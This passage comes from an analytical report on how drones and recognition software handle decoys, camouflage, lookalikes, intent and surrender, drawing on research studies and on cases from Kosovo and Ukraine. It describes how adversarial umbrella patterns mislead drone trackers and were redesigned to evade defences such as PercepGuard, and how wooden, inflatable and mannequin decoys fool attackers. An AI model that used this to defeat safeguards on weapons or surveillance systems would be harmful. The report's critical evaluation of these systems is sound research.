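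FlyTrap tests whether a drone can keep following a target that somebody has already selected, not whether software can recognise a person or a weapon. A drone that attacks an object its operator has selected might have a similar weakness in its final approach, but its designers may have added checks that the consumer drones in FlyTrap lack.

### Lookalikes, and what these tests can show about decoys

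Unlike any of the studies of camouflage or patches, the simulation in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) includes harmless objects that the software should reject. It uses vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, with one model directing four robots that defend an area. Each approaching object had a 70% chance of being a hostile drone, 15% of being a civilian drone and 15% of being a bird. The model received one picture of each object and decided whether to send robots after it.

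The researchers ran 80 games with each of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all 240 games, the models sent a robot after a bird at most once. But each model sent robots after civilian drones dozens of times or more, and Gemini did so most often, at 134 times.

Those counts are not error rates. Under the game's rules, 80 games should contain about 25 civilian drones, so the 134 must include many repeated decisions about the same drones. The model gave new orders every three or five seconds in games lasting up to a minute, so one misjudged drone could add more than ten to the total. The contrast with birds is more reliable because the rules produce equal numbers of birds and civilian drones on average.

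The pictures were easier to read than a drone crew's would be, because they were clean and static and looked the same however far away the object was. However, all three models were small ones released in 2025, so stronger ones might do better. Each order came with a one-sentence justification. In one case, the justification for capturing a civilian drone was that it appeared to be hostile, which gave the model's conclusion but no further evidence that it was right.

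The civilian drones looked like the hostile ones, although nobody had disguised them, because both were quadcopters that differed only in colour, markings and build. A decoy maker can copy those features, so deliberate decoys would probably be at least as hard to reject.

| Test | What the software saw | What it can show about decoys |
|---|---|---|
| STORE study | Real people and vehicles | Nothing direct; it gives error rates for real objects |
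| TNO study | Real vehicles, with and without camouflage | Nothing direct; it measures missed or mislabelled vehicles |
| Aerial patches | Real aircraft or cars with a pattern added | That appearance can be manipulated, in the direction of missed targets |
| FlyTrap | A real person behind a printed umbrella | That tracking software can follow a picture in place of a person |
| Vision-language simulation | Pictures of hostile drones, civilian drones and birds | How software treats harmless lookalikes, but not deliberate copies |

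Results on missed targets can't be used to estimate how often a detector reports false targets, because a detector may find more camouflaged tanks simply by reporting a tank on weaker evidence.

### Defences and opponents who adapt

Retraining has the clearest measured benefit. The TNO team's artificial camouflage raised the score on foliage by 20.1 points and on netting by 14.4. The team then gave the image-editing model 14 examples of multi-spectral camouflage and increased the share of edited images to half. The score on multi-spectral camouflage rose to 79.8, the highest of any version, but the score on all camouflaged vehicles fell to 64.9, from 69.9 with the best earlier version.

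The TNO study used a fixed set of photographs, so its figures show how much retraining helps against concealment that the developers already know about. It didn't test the retrained system against an opponent who changes camouflage in response.

Developers can also train software on harmless objects that it should ignore. Liiv and colleagues added 19,875 colour and 100 thermal pictures of birds to the training data for some of their drone detectors. This improved detection in some versions of one detector family. A detector trained with birds had the best overall result, but its lead was small and the researchers advised caution about it. The method should help more with birds than with decoys, because people can redesign decoys once a detector has learned to ignore them.

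As discussed earlier, a system with a closed list of classes could reject objects that don't closely resemble any known target, but this probably has the same limit. In the vision-language simulation, the models could leave harmless objects alone, and they did this much more reliably with birds than with civilian drones. The simulation didn't compare models with and without a rejection rule, so it didn't measure whether the rule helps.

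Using another sensor can make some attacks harder. Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained separate classifiers on the visible and infrared versions of the same aerial images of vehicles, then digitally altered the images with six attack methods. The infrared classifier resisted two of them when the attacker had designed the changes for another kind of image. The other four still defeated most of the classifiers. The infrared classifier was also slightly less accurate on unaltered images, at 73.6% compared with 76.4% for the ordinary colour classifier.

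This digital test may underestimate the benefit of infrared, because a printed pattern that confuses a colour camera may barely show up in a thermal image. It may also overestimate the benefit, because the attacker didn't prepare for both sensors at once. The test used one sensor at a time, so it doesn't measure fusion. The scale-model trials described earlier showed that fusion can find more targets without making the "real target" verdicts more reliable.

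Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence on opponents who adapt, because they redesigned their umbrella pattern to get past specific defences. One defence, PercepGuard, checks whether the tracking box changes over time as it would for a pedestrian. Another, VOGUES, compares the tracker's output with a separate detector's and checks the person's posture. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm, averaged over four tracking programs.

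| Defence | Person without an umbrella | Person with an ordinary umbrella | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard raised many alarms and few false ones against the original pattern, but it missed more than 97% of cases with the redesigned pattern. The redesign weakened the attack only a little. For the tracking program that the pattern misled most, the attack's success score fell from 78.7 to 76.8 when the researchers redesigned it to evade PercepGuard, and to 69.4 when they redesigned it to evade VOGUES.

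A third defence, VisionGuard, checks for sudden inconsistencies in the drone's movement. In a simulation, it did not detect the attack at any setting the researchers tried, including settings at which normal tracking set off the alarm. But the test included only one attack and one normal flight, each about 130 frames long.

These tests were demanding because the researchers knew how the tracking software and the defences worked, and they measured the first two defences' alarms on recorded video. An army in the field may not know which checks its opponent uses, and it seldom sees whether they raised an alarm. VOGUES may also perform better than these figures suggest. Its developers reported a detection rate of 98.4%, but they had not released one component, so Xie and colleagues had to rebuild it.

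Some other defences guarantee mathematically that a limited change to the image can't alter the result. Xie and colleagues knew of no such defence for tracking software, since the existing guarantees mostly protect against wrong labels. They also judged that cleaning up each frame before the tracker uses it would be too slow for a drone in flight.

Another problem with VOGUES is that the ordinary umbrella set off the alarm in 66.3% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the redesigned pattern. For a person already holding an umbrella, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 52.4 ÷ 66.3, or about 0.8. An alarm therefore makes it slightly less likely that the umbrella carries the redesigned pattern.

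## Tests of systems that claim to read behaviour or intent

Researchers who test software meant to read intent have used substitutes for known intentions, such as labels produced by rules and volunteers told to behave as if they planned something bad. They need substitutes because an intention can't be checked by having several people watch a clip and agree on what they saw, as an action like running can.

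### Visible actions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up ActEV (Activities in Extended Video) to compare programs that find activities in long surveillance recordings. Most of the activities are simple movements, such as opening a car door. Finding them in hours of footage is harder than naming them in a short clip, because whoever cut the clip has already located the activity.

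ActEV measures the share of activities a program misses when its false alarms take up a fixed fraction of the time, such as 2%. For a camera that runs all day, 2% is about 29 minutes of false alarms per activity. MEVA, a video collection made for this kind of research, covers 37 activities. At 2% for each, one camera could produce almost 18 hours of false alarms a day, counting overlapping alarms separately.

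About 100 actors performed the scenes in the MEVA dataset at a closed site. One of its labels is "person steals object", which depends on who owns the object and whether the person has permission to take it. A script can specify both for actors, but someone who picks up another person's bag on a real street may be a thief, a friend or the owner's son.

The drone study *Eye in the Sky* (2018) tried something closer to threat detection. Its network located 14 points on each person's body and used the pose to pick out people who were punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking or strangling. The data were 2,000 images, taken from 2 to 8 m up, of 25 volunteers aged 18 to 25 acting out the violence. The Verge reported at the time that the system's accuracy was 94% but fell to 79% with ten people in the picture.

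The images contained 10,863 figures, 47% of them violent. If a program flagged 90% of violent people and 10% of everyone else, 89% of the people it flagged in these images would be violent. In a crowd where one person in a thousand is violent, that share would fall to 0.9%. The volunteers were also only pretending to fight, so every "violent" label was wrong as a description of intent.

Footage of real violence is scarce, and *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) reports difficulty finding security footage that showed handguns. The study used 952 images from 12 YouTube clips of shooting practice and another 650 from four sequences in the video game Watch Dogs 2. Such images mostly show people shooting or posing to shoot, so they are poor training data for recognising a guard who carries a gun all day and never fires it.

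*UAV-GESTURE* (2019) used a hovering drone to film 10 people as they performed 13 signals used to direct aircraft and helicopters. The 119 clips total less than 25 minutes. An initial classifier identified the correct signal 91.9% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often it would mistake other movements, such as waving at a friend or brushing away a fly, for signals.

Some reported accuracies are much too high because of how researchers divided their data. Varga's *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) re-examined a system with near-perfect scores for recognising gestures made to a rescue drone. Its developers, Liu and Szirányi, had assigned individual frames at random to training or testing. If someone waves for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, a random split might put 240 of the 300 similar frames in the training set and 60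 in the test set. The network can then score well by learning that person's build and habits, which won't help it recognise a stranger's gestures.

A fairer test uses people who don't appear in the training data. Kawatsu, Koss and colleagues did this in *Gesture Recognition for Robotic Control Using Deep Learning* with about 4,000 still images, and their system recognised more than 99% of them. For gestures that can only be recognised from a sequence of images, the figure was about 80%, with a smaller dataset. Recognising clear poses made for a nearby camera therefore seems manageable, but drone crews usually watch people who are farther away and aren't posing.

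### Threat labels made by rules

Two papers from 2026 describe programs that label the intent of aircraft and drones from flight tracks, not video. Their tests have a weakness that could also affect a video system.

Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, designed a program to tell a combat pilot whether another aircraft is hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. Suitable real data isn't public, so they simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each of eight types, including bombers, airliners and air-to-air missiles. The program first estimates the type from speed, altitude, turn rate and radar reflection. It then checks three rules about movement:

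1. The other aircraft is getting closer.
2. It is pointing towards the pilot's aircraft.
3. If it is behind the pilot's aircraft, the two are flying in broadly the same direction.

An aircraft that follows these rules counts as "attacking". The intent label depends on that result and on the type of aircraft.

| Type | "Attacking" movement | Other movement |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber, fighter or air-to-air missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
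| Military helicopter, small drone or unresolved type | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

One cell of the table has two labels because the paper's definitions of "hostile" and "suspicious" overlap there. The table never classifies a bomber as non-hostile, even when it is flying home, and it classifies a hijacked airliner heading straight for the pilot as suspicious at most. The program has no input for which side an aircraft belongs to, so it would probably classify an allied fighter approaching from behind to join the formation as hostile.

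The program matched the intent labels for 93% of the one-second test segments. But the researchers had used the movement rules to make those labels, and they also gave the program the rules' results as inputs. The test therefore measured how well the program could reconstruct a known definition when it sometimes misidentified the type of aircraft. It couldn't measure whether that definition correctly identifies pilots who mean to attack.

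In a hypothetical group of 100 fighters approaching nose-first, 10 intend to shoot and 90 only want a closer look. The rules label all 100 hostile. A program that agrees with the rules 93% of the time labels about 93 of them hostile, but only about 9 of those intend to shoot. If engineers raise the agreement to 100%, the program labels all 100 hostile and is correct for only 10, so its precision is still 10%.

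In the paper's examples, the labels closely follow movement. When a simulated missile veered away from the pilot's aircraft, its intent label changed from hostile to suspicious, although a missile has no intentions. A fighter's label went from suspicious to hostile and back as it turned towards the pilot and then away. A real pilot circling for a second attack would get the same change of label even though he intended to attack throughout.

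The simulated flights are also not very realistic. Airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres per second, less than half their normal cruising speed, while military helicopters can reach 250, far faster than any helicopter has flown. Bombers have the same speed range as airliners, and the program has trouble distinguishing them. Bhutia and colleagues sensibly let it output "bomber or airliner" when the evidence is unclear. When scoring whole flights, they counted this output as correct for either type, which is reasonable for a warning but not for a decision to shoot.

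Bhutia and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs, and agreement on intent fell from 93% to about 75% at the highest noise level. Deception is a different problem because an opponent who knows the rules wouldn't depart from them at random. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model deception.

*DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a system that detects drones and sorts their flights into six classes of intent, from "civilian delivery" to "attack". Bayizere, an independent researcher, calls these classes "authored constructions". He defines an attack as a fast, straight approach followed by a rapid descent, but a news crew's drone might fly the same way when rushing to land on a low battery. He checked his simulated harmless flights against 600 real aircraft tracks but had no comparable record of hostile flights.

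In a revised version of the paper, he reports the results of building and testing the system. The intent classifier was right 94.9% of the time on 30-second stretches of simulated flight. A much simpler method, using eight summary statistics, was right 89.9% of the time on the same stretches and up to 100% on complete flights. The classes were easy to separate because the simulation made them fly differently. In the part that analyses groups of drones, the simple method scored 99.5%, compared with 98.5% for the neural network.

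When Bayizere changed several conditions of the simulation at once, accuracy fell to 60–62%. He gives 25% as the accuracy expected from guessing, which implies four equally likely classes, so this test may not have covered all six. He also expects that a skilled opponent could imitate civilian flight until the drone is close. According to his original description, the movements that reveal an attack appear only in the last 5 to 8 seconds of the 30-second window, which leaves little time to respond if the drone is already diving.

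Bayizere also found and fixed a fault in how the system combined its three detectors' results. Each detector gave an answer and a confidence score, and the software treated high confidence as evidence of a drone even when the answer was "no drone". He discovered this by running the system on recordings that contained only background noise. All three detectors correctly reported no drone, but the system calculated a threat score of 0.68, which on its own scale is a "critical" alert that calls for immediate response units.

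His sound detector shows how a test can mislead even with real recordings. The detector was 98.1% accurate, but a method using four simple statistics reached 93.3%, because the recordings without drones came from unrelated sound collections. A program could score well by recognising which collection a recording came from. A test of human intent would have the same flaw if its "hostile" clips came from a battlefield and its "harmless" ones from a shopping street.

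### Concealed intent in people

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used trained observers instead of software in its SPOT programme (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques). Officers at airports watched for behaviour thought to indicate stress, fear or deception, and sent passengers who showed enough of it for further screening.

The programme had cost about $900 million by November 2013, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended limiting its funding. The GAO had examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people who rely on behavioural signs detect deception about as well as they would by chance, or slightly better.

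The Department of Homeland Security tried to validate SPOT in a 2011 study that compared passengers chosen by SPOT officers with others chosen at random. Attackers are too rare to count, so the study counted outcomes such as arrests, forged documents and prohibited items. The officers' choices produced more of these than random selection did, but the GAO found the data unreliable. Even with good data, the study would have shown only that SPOT finds people with something to hide, such as a forged passport, and not that it finds people who intend to attack an aircraft.

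The TSA later revised its list to 36 signs. In 2017, the GAO checked the 178 sources the agency cited in support of the new list and found valid evidence for only eight of the signs. These findings concern human observers, but a program trained on the same signs would have the same problem, since measuring a sign consistently doesn't help if it has little connection with intent.

The department's FAST project (Future Attribute Screening Technology) instead used sensors to measure things like heart rate, breathing and eye movements from a distance while volunteers went through a screening interview. The researchers told some volunteers to plan a disruptive act, so they knew who was supposed to have bad intentions. Nature reported in 2011 that the system had been about 70% accurate in the laboratory.

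If such a system correctly classified 70% of attackers and 70% of everyone else, and one traveller in a million were an attacker, it would flag about 300,000 innocent people for every million screened and miss the attacker three times in ten.

Acted intent is also a weak substitute for real intent. A volunteer with a secret task knows that nobody will die or go to prison. If his pulse rises, the sensors may be detecting the strain of keeping a secret or of performing for researchers. A real attacker may be terrified, or may be calm because he has rehearsed or believes he is doing right. The innocent volunteers are unrepresentative too, because real travellers may be late, afraid of flying or worried about a visa. A drone operator has even less evidence, since a camera high above a street usually can't measure a pulse and the people below aren't answering questions.

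### Surrender

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports that critics argue autonomous weapons can't recognise the subtle cues that distinguish active fighters from people who are trying to surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. These critics see a problem even with surrender, which ought to be easier to recognise than a concealed plan because the person surrendering wants the other side to understand.

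Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, made the most detailed case that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. He identified three of them:

1. The person intends to stop fighting and submit to the other side's control.
2. The person intends the other side to perceive this.
3. The person intends to make it so clear that failing to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable.

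Signs of these intentions differ between countries and kinds of military unit, and the two sides in a war may not share conventions. A program built to recognise a list of gestures may therefore miss a sincere surrender.

Sparrow also thought a machine would struggle to recognise the gesture, since it would have to notice that a soldier had dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands. This objection is weaker now that software can recognise simple poses in people it hasn't seen before, at least in good conditions. But the way a machine identifies soldiers can still conflict with recognising their surrender. Sparrow suggested that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who has just laid his rifle at his feet and raised his hands would still match that description.

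Rolly's *A Data Capture and Gesture Recognition System to Enable Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a 2025 student project for the US Army that used a vision-language model to recognise gestures. The system recorded colour and depth video, selected key frames and chose among seven upper-body military gestures, and it was right about 80% of the time. The reported accuracy covers only those seven gestures, which were search-and-rescue commands made by people who wanted the robot to obey.

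*FR-GESTURE* (2026) presents 12 signals that firefighters and other emergency workers can use to direct a robot. One of them, raised hands, means "I need help". Even perfect detection of raised hands would not show whether a person was surrendering or calling for help. Other signals depend on small details. Thumbs up with both hands at head height means "OK to go", while hands stretched out at the same height with thumbs down means "evacuate the area". A distant camera could record the arms clearly but not the thumbs.

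#### Agreed signals

Sparrow himself considered the objection that armies could agree on surrender signals a machine can recognise, and he found it plausible for some kinds of warfare. Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and getting on top of the tank or standing beside it. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. These signs are large, fairly standard and unlikely to occur by accident. Sparrow noted that air-to-air combat has no widely accepted way to surrender, so a machine would have no standard signal to recognise.

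Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry. Sparrow discussed an electronic "surrender beacon" that would transmit an internationally agreed signal. Every tank or warship could conceivably be fitted with one, but he thought it wildly implausible that all insurgents would carry one. A beacon would also simplify the machine's task only if it were the sole accepted way to surrender to such a weapon, since the machine would otherwise have to recognise other signs as well. Under that rule, soldiers whose beacon was lost or broken could stand in the open with their hands up and remain targets.

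*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes machine-readable signs to protect medical units and wounded soldiers, also describes an alternative that treats a person's situation as a kind of emblem. Software would recognise people taking part in combat and exclude everyone else. The researchers suggest training it on videos from the internet or from internal military recordings, and recognise that it would need protection against deliberate manipulation. This approach would depend less on signals, but it would be difficult to decide what counts as taking part, since someone carrying a box towards a trench may be bringing ammunition or bandages.

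Sparrow examined a similar restriction, under which weapons would attack only forces that were firing. Those forces clearly haven't surrendered. But he expected troops to learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon was near, which they may lawfully do. The restriction would then protect many people who weren't surrendering as well as those who were.

#### Feigned surrender

Soldiers can raise their hands to fake a surrender. If the gesture looks exactly the same as in a real surrender, software can't use it to tell the two apart, however accurately it detects raised hands. The observer has to rely on context, such as what the same unit did an hour earlier.

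Sparrow pointed out that targets could easily exploit a weapon that accepted every sign of surrender, by signalling surrender whenever it threatened them and fighting again once it had moved on. But a weapon that ignored such signals after being deceived once might kill people who were really surrendering the second time. To attack a unit that signals surrender again, the machine would have to be confident that the first surrender was false and that the second had the same motive.

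A surrender can be ambiguous even when it is sincere. A drone can't take prisoners, so soldiers who surrender to one may stop fighting and wait for troops to take custody of them. Sparrow argued that if no troops come within a reasonable time, the soldiers may return to the war. He worried that armies would then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

#### People who cannot signal

An unconscious soldier can't raise his hands, and a badly wounded one may be unable to drop his rifle. The law of war protects both if they are out of the fight, but they can't use an agreed gesture to show it. On video, a man lying still could be unconscious, dead, asleep or waiting to shoot. A warm body on a thermal camera makes it less likely that he died hours ago but doesn't distinguish between the other explanations.

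Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that the protected group may be larger still. In their example, tanks in an empty desert meet foot soldiers who have only small arms and no visible means of calling for help. The soldiers are healthy and haven't surrendered, but they can't harm the tanks or affect their mission, so Umbrello and Wood think they could count as *hors de combat*. If the tanks were escorting infantry, the same soldiers could inflict casualties and would not count as *hors de combat*.

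If that is right, a camera pointed only at the soldiers can't provide the answer, which also depends on what the attacking force consists of and what the soldiers could do to it. The view is contestable. Umbrello and Wood acknowledge that armies routinely attack people who can't hit back, and that there will be reasonable disagreement even about the example they use. The case of the unconscious soldier doesn't depend on their wider argument.

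#### How reliable recognition would have to be

Sparrow set out three possible standards for how well a machine must recognise surrender: as well as soldiers actually do in battle, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Someone who cares mainly about reducing deaths might accept the first, since a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would save lives. Someone who thinks each surrendering person has a right not to be attacked might insist on a higher standard.

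An accuracy of 80% on seven robot commands can't be compared with any of these standards. A useful comparison would require soldiers and software to judge the same scenes, including failed, false and ambiguous attempts to surrender. It would also need separate counts of attacks on people who had surrendered and cases where people who hadn't were spared.

How much the machine must recognise by itself also depends on how long it operates alone. If an operator watches a target and launches a weapon that arrives seconds later, the operator can check for surrender. Sparrow contrasts this with a weapon that searches a wide area for a long time and may attack people nobody has looked at.

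### Finding out what people intended

None of these tests used real combat footage in which someone had independently established what the people meant to do. The earlier simulation, in which vision-language models sent robots after civilian drones, did not either. Its pictures were labelled "hostile" or "civilian", so it tested whether the models could recognise the kind of drone, not the pilot's plans.

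A better test would need evidence from outside the video, because a test based on the judgments of analysts who watched the same video measures agreement with their guesses. Captured orders might show that a unit had been told to attack, and interviews might show that a man digging beside a road was repairing a pipe. But orders don't prove that a particular soldier meant to obey, and people who survive an attack have reasons to describe themselves as harmless.

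Later events provide seemingly more objective but incomplete evidence of intent. If a bomb explodes where somebody was digging, that is strong evidence that the person was planting it. If nothing happens, the person may have been harmless or may have abandoned the plan. If a drone kills someone whom the software labelled hostile, nobody can observe what that person would have done next. A military that learned only from strikes it had carried out would therefore often lack the evidence to identify its false alarms.

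Researchers could much more easily test the narrower claim that a program can predict whether a person will raise a weapon or enter a building within the next 30 seconds. They could check each prediction against the rest of the recording. For the test to be useful, the recordings would have to include ordinary days as well as attacks, and people and places missing from the training data. A good score would show that the program can predict certain movements in those conditions, but not that it can identify intent, since someone might raise a weapon to attack, to defend himself or to hand it over.

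## Decoys in war: what has been observed

Unlike testers, attackers in a battle don't know which objects are real, and they may learn that they struck a decoy only if someone later visits the site. The best-documented case of such visits is Kosovo in 1999. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days that spring to stop its forces from driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. After the Yugoslav army withdrew, NATO sent a team to see what its pilots had hit.

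### Kosovo: claims, wrecks and decoys

The Yugoslav army had dispersed and hidden its tanks and guns. Pilots mostly searched for them from above 10,000 feet (about 3,000 m) to avoid anti-aircraft fire. At the end of the war, NATO officials claimed to have disabled 150 tanks, but they had cut that to 110 by July, when the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported on the dispute over the count. The Pentagon's figure in June was 120.

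| | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon estimate, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Successful strikes, NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Wrecks found by NATO's ground team | 26 | 12 or 18 | 20 |
| Losses admitted by the Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

The first column includes self-propelled guns because they look like tanks from the air. A minister's answer in UK Parliament (2000) divides the 26 wrecks into 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, and lists 12 wrecked personnel carriers. Newsweek, which had obtained the ground team's draft report, reported 18.

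NATO's September figures include vehicles that were damaged but not destroyed, so they needn't match the number of wrecks. Pilots had reported 181 hits on tanks, and Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gave NATO's breakdown of them:

| What NATO concluded | Reports |
|---|---|
| Hit, with a wreck found on the ground | 26 |
| Hit, according to other evidence | 67 |
| Second report of a hit already counted | 19 |
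| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

Known decoys accounted for nine of the 181 reported hits, or 5%. *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) reports that the investigators identified 25 decoys across all types of vehicle. Its author had worked for the Air Force as a consultant on its analysis of the campaign. CBS News reported that NATO had lowered its totals because some targets were decoys and others had been hit more than once. But known decoys explain little of the difference between 181 reported hits and 26 wrecks. Most of it comes from the 127 reports in which nobody found a wreck and NATO either relied on other evidence or reached no conclusion.

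Newsweek accused NATO of a cover-up in May 2000. Its reporter John Barry then argued in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) with Stephen Aubin, who had defended the official count. The magazine belongs to an association that promotes air power.

Barry and Aubin disagreed about whether the Yugoslav army had removed its damaged vehicles. Barry wrote that the ground team had looked for drag marks and found none, and had found no debris in the craters. Aubin replied that NATO had video of transporters carrying off covered equipment. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) pointed out that the team had started late. When it reached the sites in July, the most recent strikes were four weeks old and the earliest about three months old.

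The Yugoslav withdrawal doesn't settle the matter either. Fisk (1999) reported in *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* that NATO officers had logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage alone. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, estimated that there were originally 350 in Kosovo. If both figures are right, at most 100 tanks were lost or still visibly damaged, which is just compatible with NATO's figure of 93. But other estimates of the original number ranged from 300 to 400, and crews may have repaired some damaged tanks before they left.

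The argument over what counted as confirmation matters more for decoys. NATO accepted a pilot's report if at least one other source supported it. According to Barry, 55% of the accepted strikes had only one such source, and in just over 40% of those, that source was a flash recorded by a satellite's infrared sensors. These cases would make up more than a fifth of all accepted strikes. A flash shows that a bomb exploded, but a bomb makes much the same flash whether it hits a steel tank or a plywood one, so the flash has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that the target was real.

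Aubin answered that NATO's investigators regarded the single source in these cases as definitive, but he didn't address the flashes. If Barry was right about the flashes, some strikes that NATO counted as hits on real vehicles may have hit decoys.

Barry made a similar point about artillery. The ground team had left gun positions out of its survey because intelligence staff couldn't confirm that the positions had ever held real equipment, yet NATO's final assessment counted 389 guns and mortars as hit.

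#### How many decoys?

Without the 19 duplicates, there were 162 reports of hits on tanks. Decoys made up 6% of those reports if the nine known decoys were the only ones, and 43% if all 60 unconfirmed targets were decoys too. The higher figure is very unlikely, because some bombs miss and pilots also mistake ordinary vehicles for tanks. According to Barry, the ground team found many wrecked trucks and civilian vehicles where pilots had reported destroying armour, and thought it reasonable to assume that pilots had misidentified some of them.

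But nine is probably too low. In July 1999, the Los Angeles Times wrote that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were clearly decoys made of wood and plastic sheeting. A bomb may leave little of such a decoy for a team to find weeks later.

Even an exact count of the decoys that NATO hit wouldn't show how often decoys fooled pilots. If pilots examined 50 decoys and attacked 25, half passed as real. If they examined 500 and attacked 25, only 5% did. There seems to be no record of how many decoys the pilots saw and left alone.

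A bombed decoy also doesn't prove that the pilot believed it was real. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) draws on the 28 combat missions he flew over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft. He says decoys were difficult to tell from real targets at that altitude, so pilots often attacked whatever they found without worrying much about the difference. If the object disappeared when the bomb hit, it had probably been a decoy. Haun thinks this was sensible when targets were scarce and bombs plentiful, which fits the earlier calculation that even a small chance of hitting a real tank can justify using a cheap weapon. Pilots may therefore have attacked some of the 25 decoys knowing they might not be real.

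An anonymous Yugoslav official gave Fisk another reason decoys could succeed. Missile crews fired, moved their batteries and left mock-ups in their place, he said, because NATO needed at least 12 hours to identify the position from photographs and return to bomb it. If this is true, analysts could have correctly identified a real battery and still sent a pilot to bomb a fake. But the official had an interest in making NATO look foolish, and he wrongly claimed that Tomahawk missiles found their targets partly by heat. The Tomahawks of that time used satellite signals, terrain height and stored pictures.

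Kosovo can't provide an error rate for recognition software, because A-10 pilots like Haun searched with their own eyes and image-stabilised binoculars. Cameras have also improved a great deal since then. Haun says that with the targeting camera he used over Afghanistan in 2004, he could often tell from a similar altitude whether a person on a trail was a man or a woman by their walk, though he doesn't say how often he was able to check.

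### Ukraine: decoys in drone swarms

Russia has sent unarmed decoys along with its armed drones since 2024. An essay in War on the Rocks describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens their radar echo, so they look enough like armed Shahed drones on radar for defenders to treat them as a threat. The essay cites media reports that half the drones in these swarms were decoys.

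When half the drones in a swarm are decoys, a defender who can't tell them from armed drones will waste half of the interceptors. Suppose a swarm has 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, and the defender needs one interceptor for each. The decoys cost less than $10,000 apiece, so less than $500,000 in total. Western interceptor missiles cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. At $500,000 each, the defender would spend $25 million shooting down decoys. With the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs $2,500, the defender would spend $125,000 on the same 50 decoys, which could be less than Russia paid for them. A defender with enough cheap interceptors can afford to shoot at everything, and so has less need to recognise decoys.

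The reported share of one half applies to flying objects that imitate a radar echo, and Russia can change it from one attack to the next. It therefore can't serve as a base rate for tanks or trucks seen by a drone's camera. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for ground vehicles.

### Wooden and inflatable equipment

Ukraine uses cheap wooden copies of guns and armoured vehicles to mislead Russian drone operators, according to TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields*. In one incident, a Russian BM-35 attack drone hit what Moscow identified as an F-16 fighter at Ukraine's Kanatove airfield. Analysts working from public images and video later concluded that the aircraft was an imitation.

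At Kanatove, a decoy drew a weapon, and the side that fired it publicly reported the target as a real aircraft. The case is useful because both that claim and its correction are public. But it doesn't show whether a person chose the target during the flight, whether planners had chosen it beforehand from other pictures, or whether software had labelled it at any stage.

Russia also uses decoys on the ground. The Daily Telegraph's investigation of November 2026 covered several Chinese suppliers, including Gauss, which operates under several names. Some suppliers claim to have completed hundreds of orders, though they have reason to exaggerate. TechRadar mentions earlier documentation of Chinese-made copies in Russian service, which is better evidence that at least some reached the army.

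The total is much harder to establish because the customs figures also cover camping equipment. Russian media reported decoy purchases worth almost $600,000 in 2021, before the full-scale invasion. At $500 apiece, roughly the price of the cheapest Chinese aircraft copies, even that modest sum would buy about 1,200 decoys. The number now deployed and the number Ukrainian crews have attacked are not publicly known.

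### Mannequin gun crews

Russian troops set up mannequin gun crews in November 2026. They also placed mannequins in small shelters and dugouts along highways, according to UNN, which relayed a report by The Moscow Times. UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) describes a video of several of the fake gun crews and says their vehicles no longer run.

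Both agencies inferred from the circumstances that the mannequins were probably meant to fool drones with machine vision. Since May, Ukraine had intensified its attacks on the trucks and fuel tankers that supply Russian forces along the highway to Crimea, and real gun crews had not protected the road well enough. Russian military bloggers said that Ukraine was using Hornet-2 drones there, which can identify targets by themselves. The mannequins might also be meant to fool human operators, or to make a road look better defended than it is.

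No reliable data show whether the mannequins work. Measuring their effect would require knowing how many drones attacked mannequins, how many flew past them, and what the drones would have attacked otherwise. A mannequin diverts a drone only if the drone would otherwise have attacked a real target, such as a fuel tanker. If the drone would have found no target anyway, Ukraine has lost only the price of the drone.

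Because these vehicles are real but out of use, what counts as a recognition error is also unclear. A detector that reports a vehicle is right about the object, although it may be wrong if it reports the mannequin as a person. An operator who attacks the position because they think it threatens other drones makes a different mistake, about whether anyone there can shoot.

### How crews check what they see

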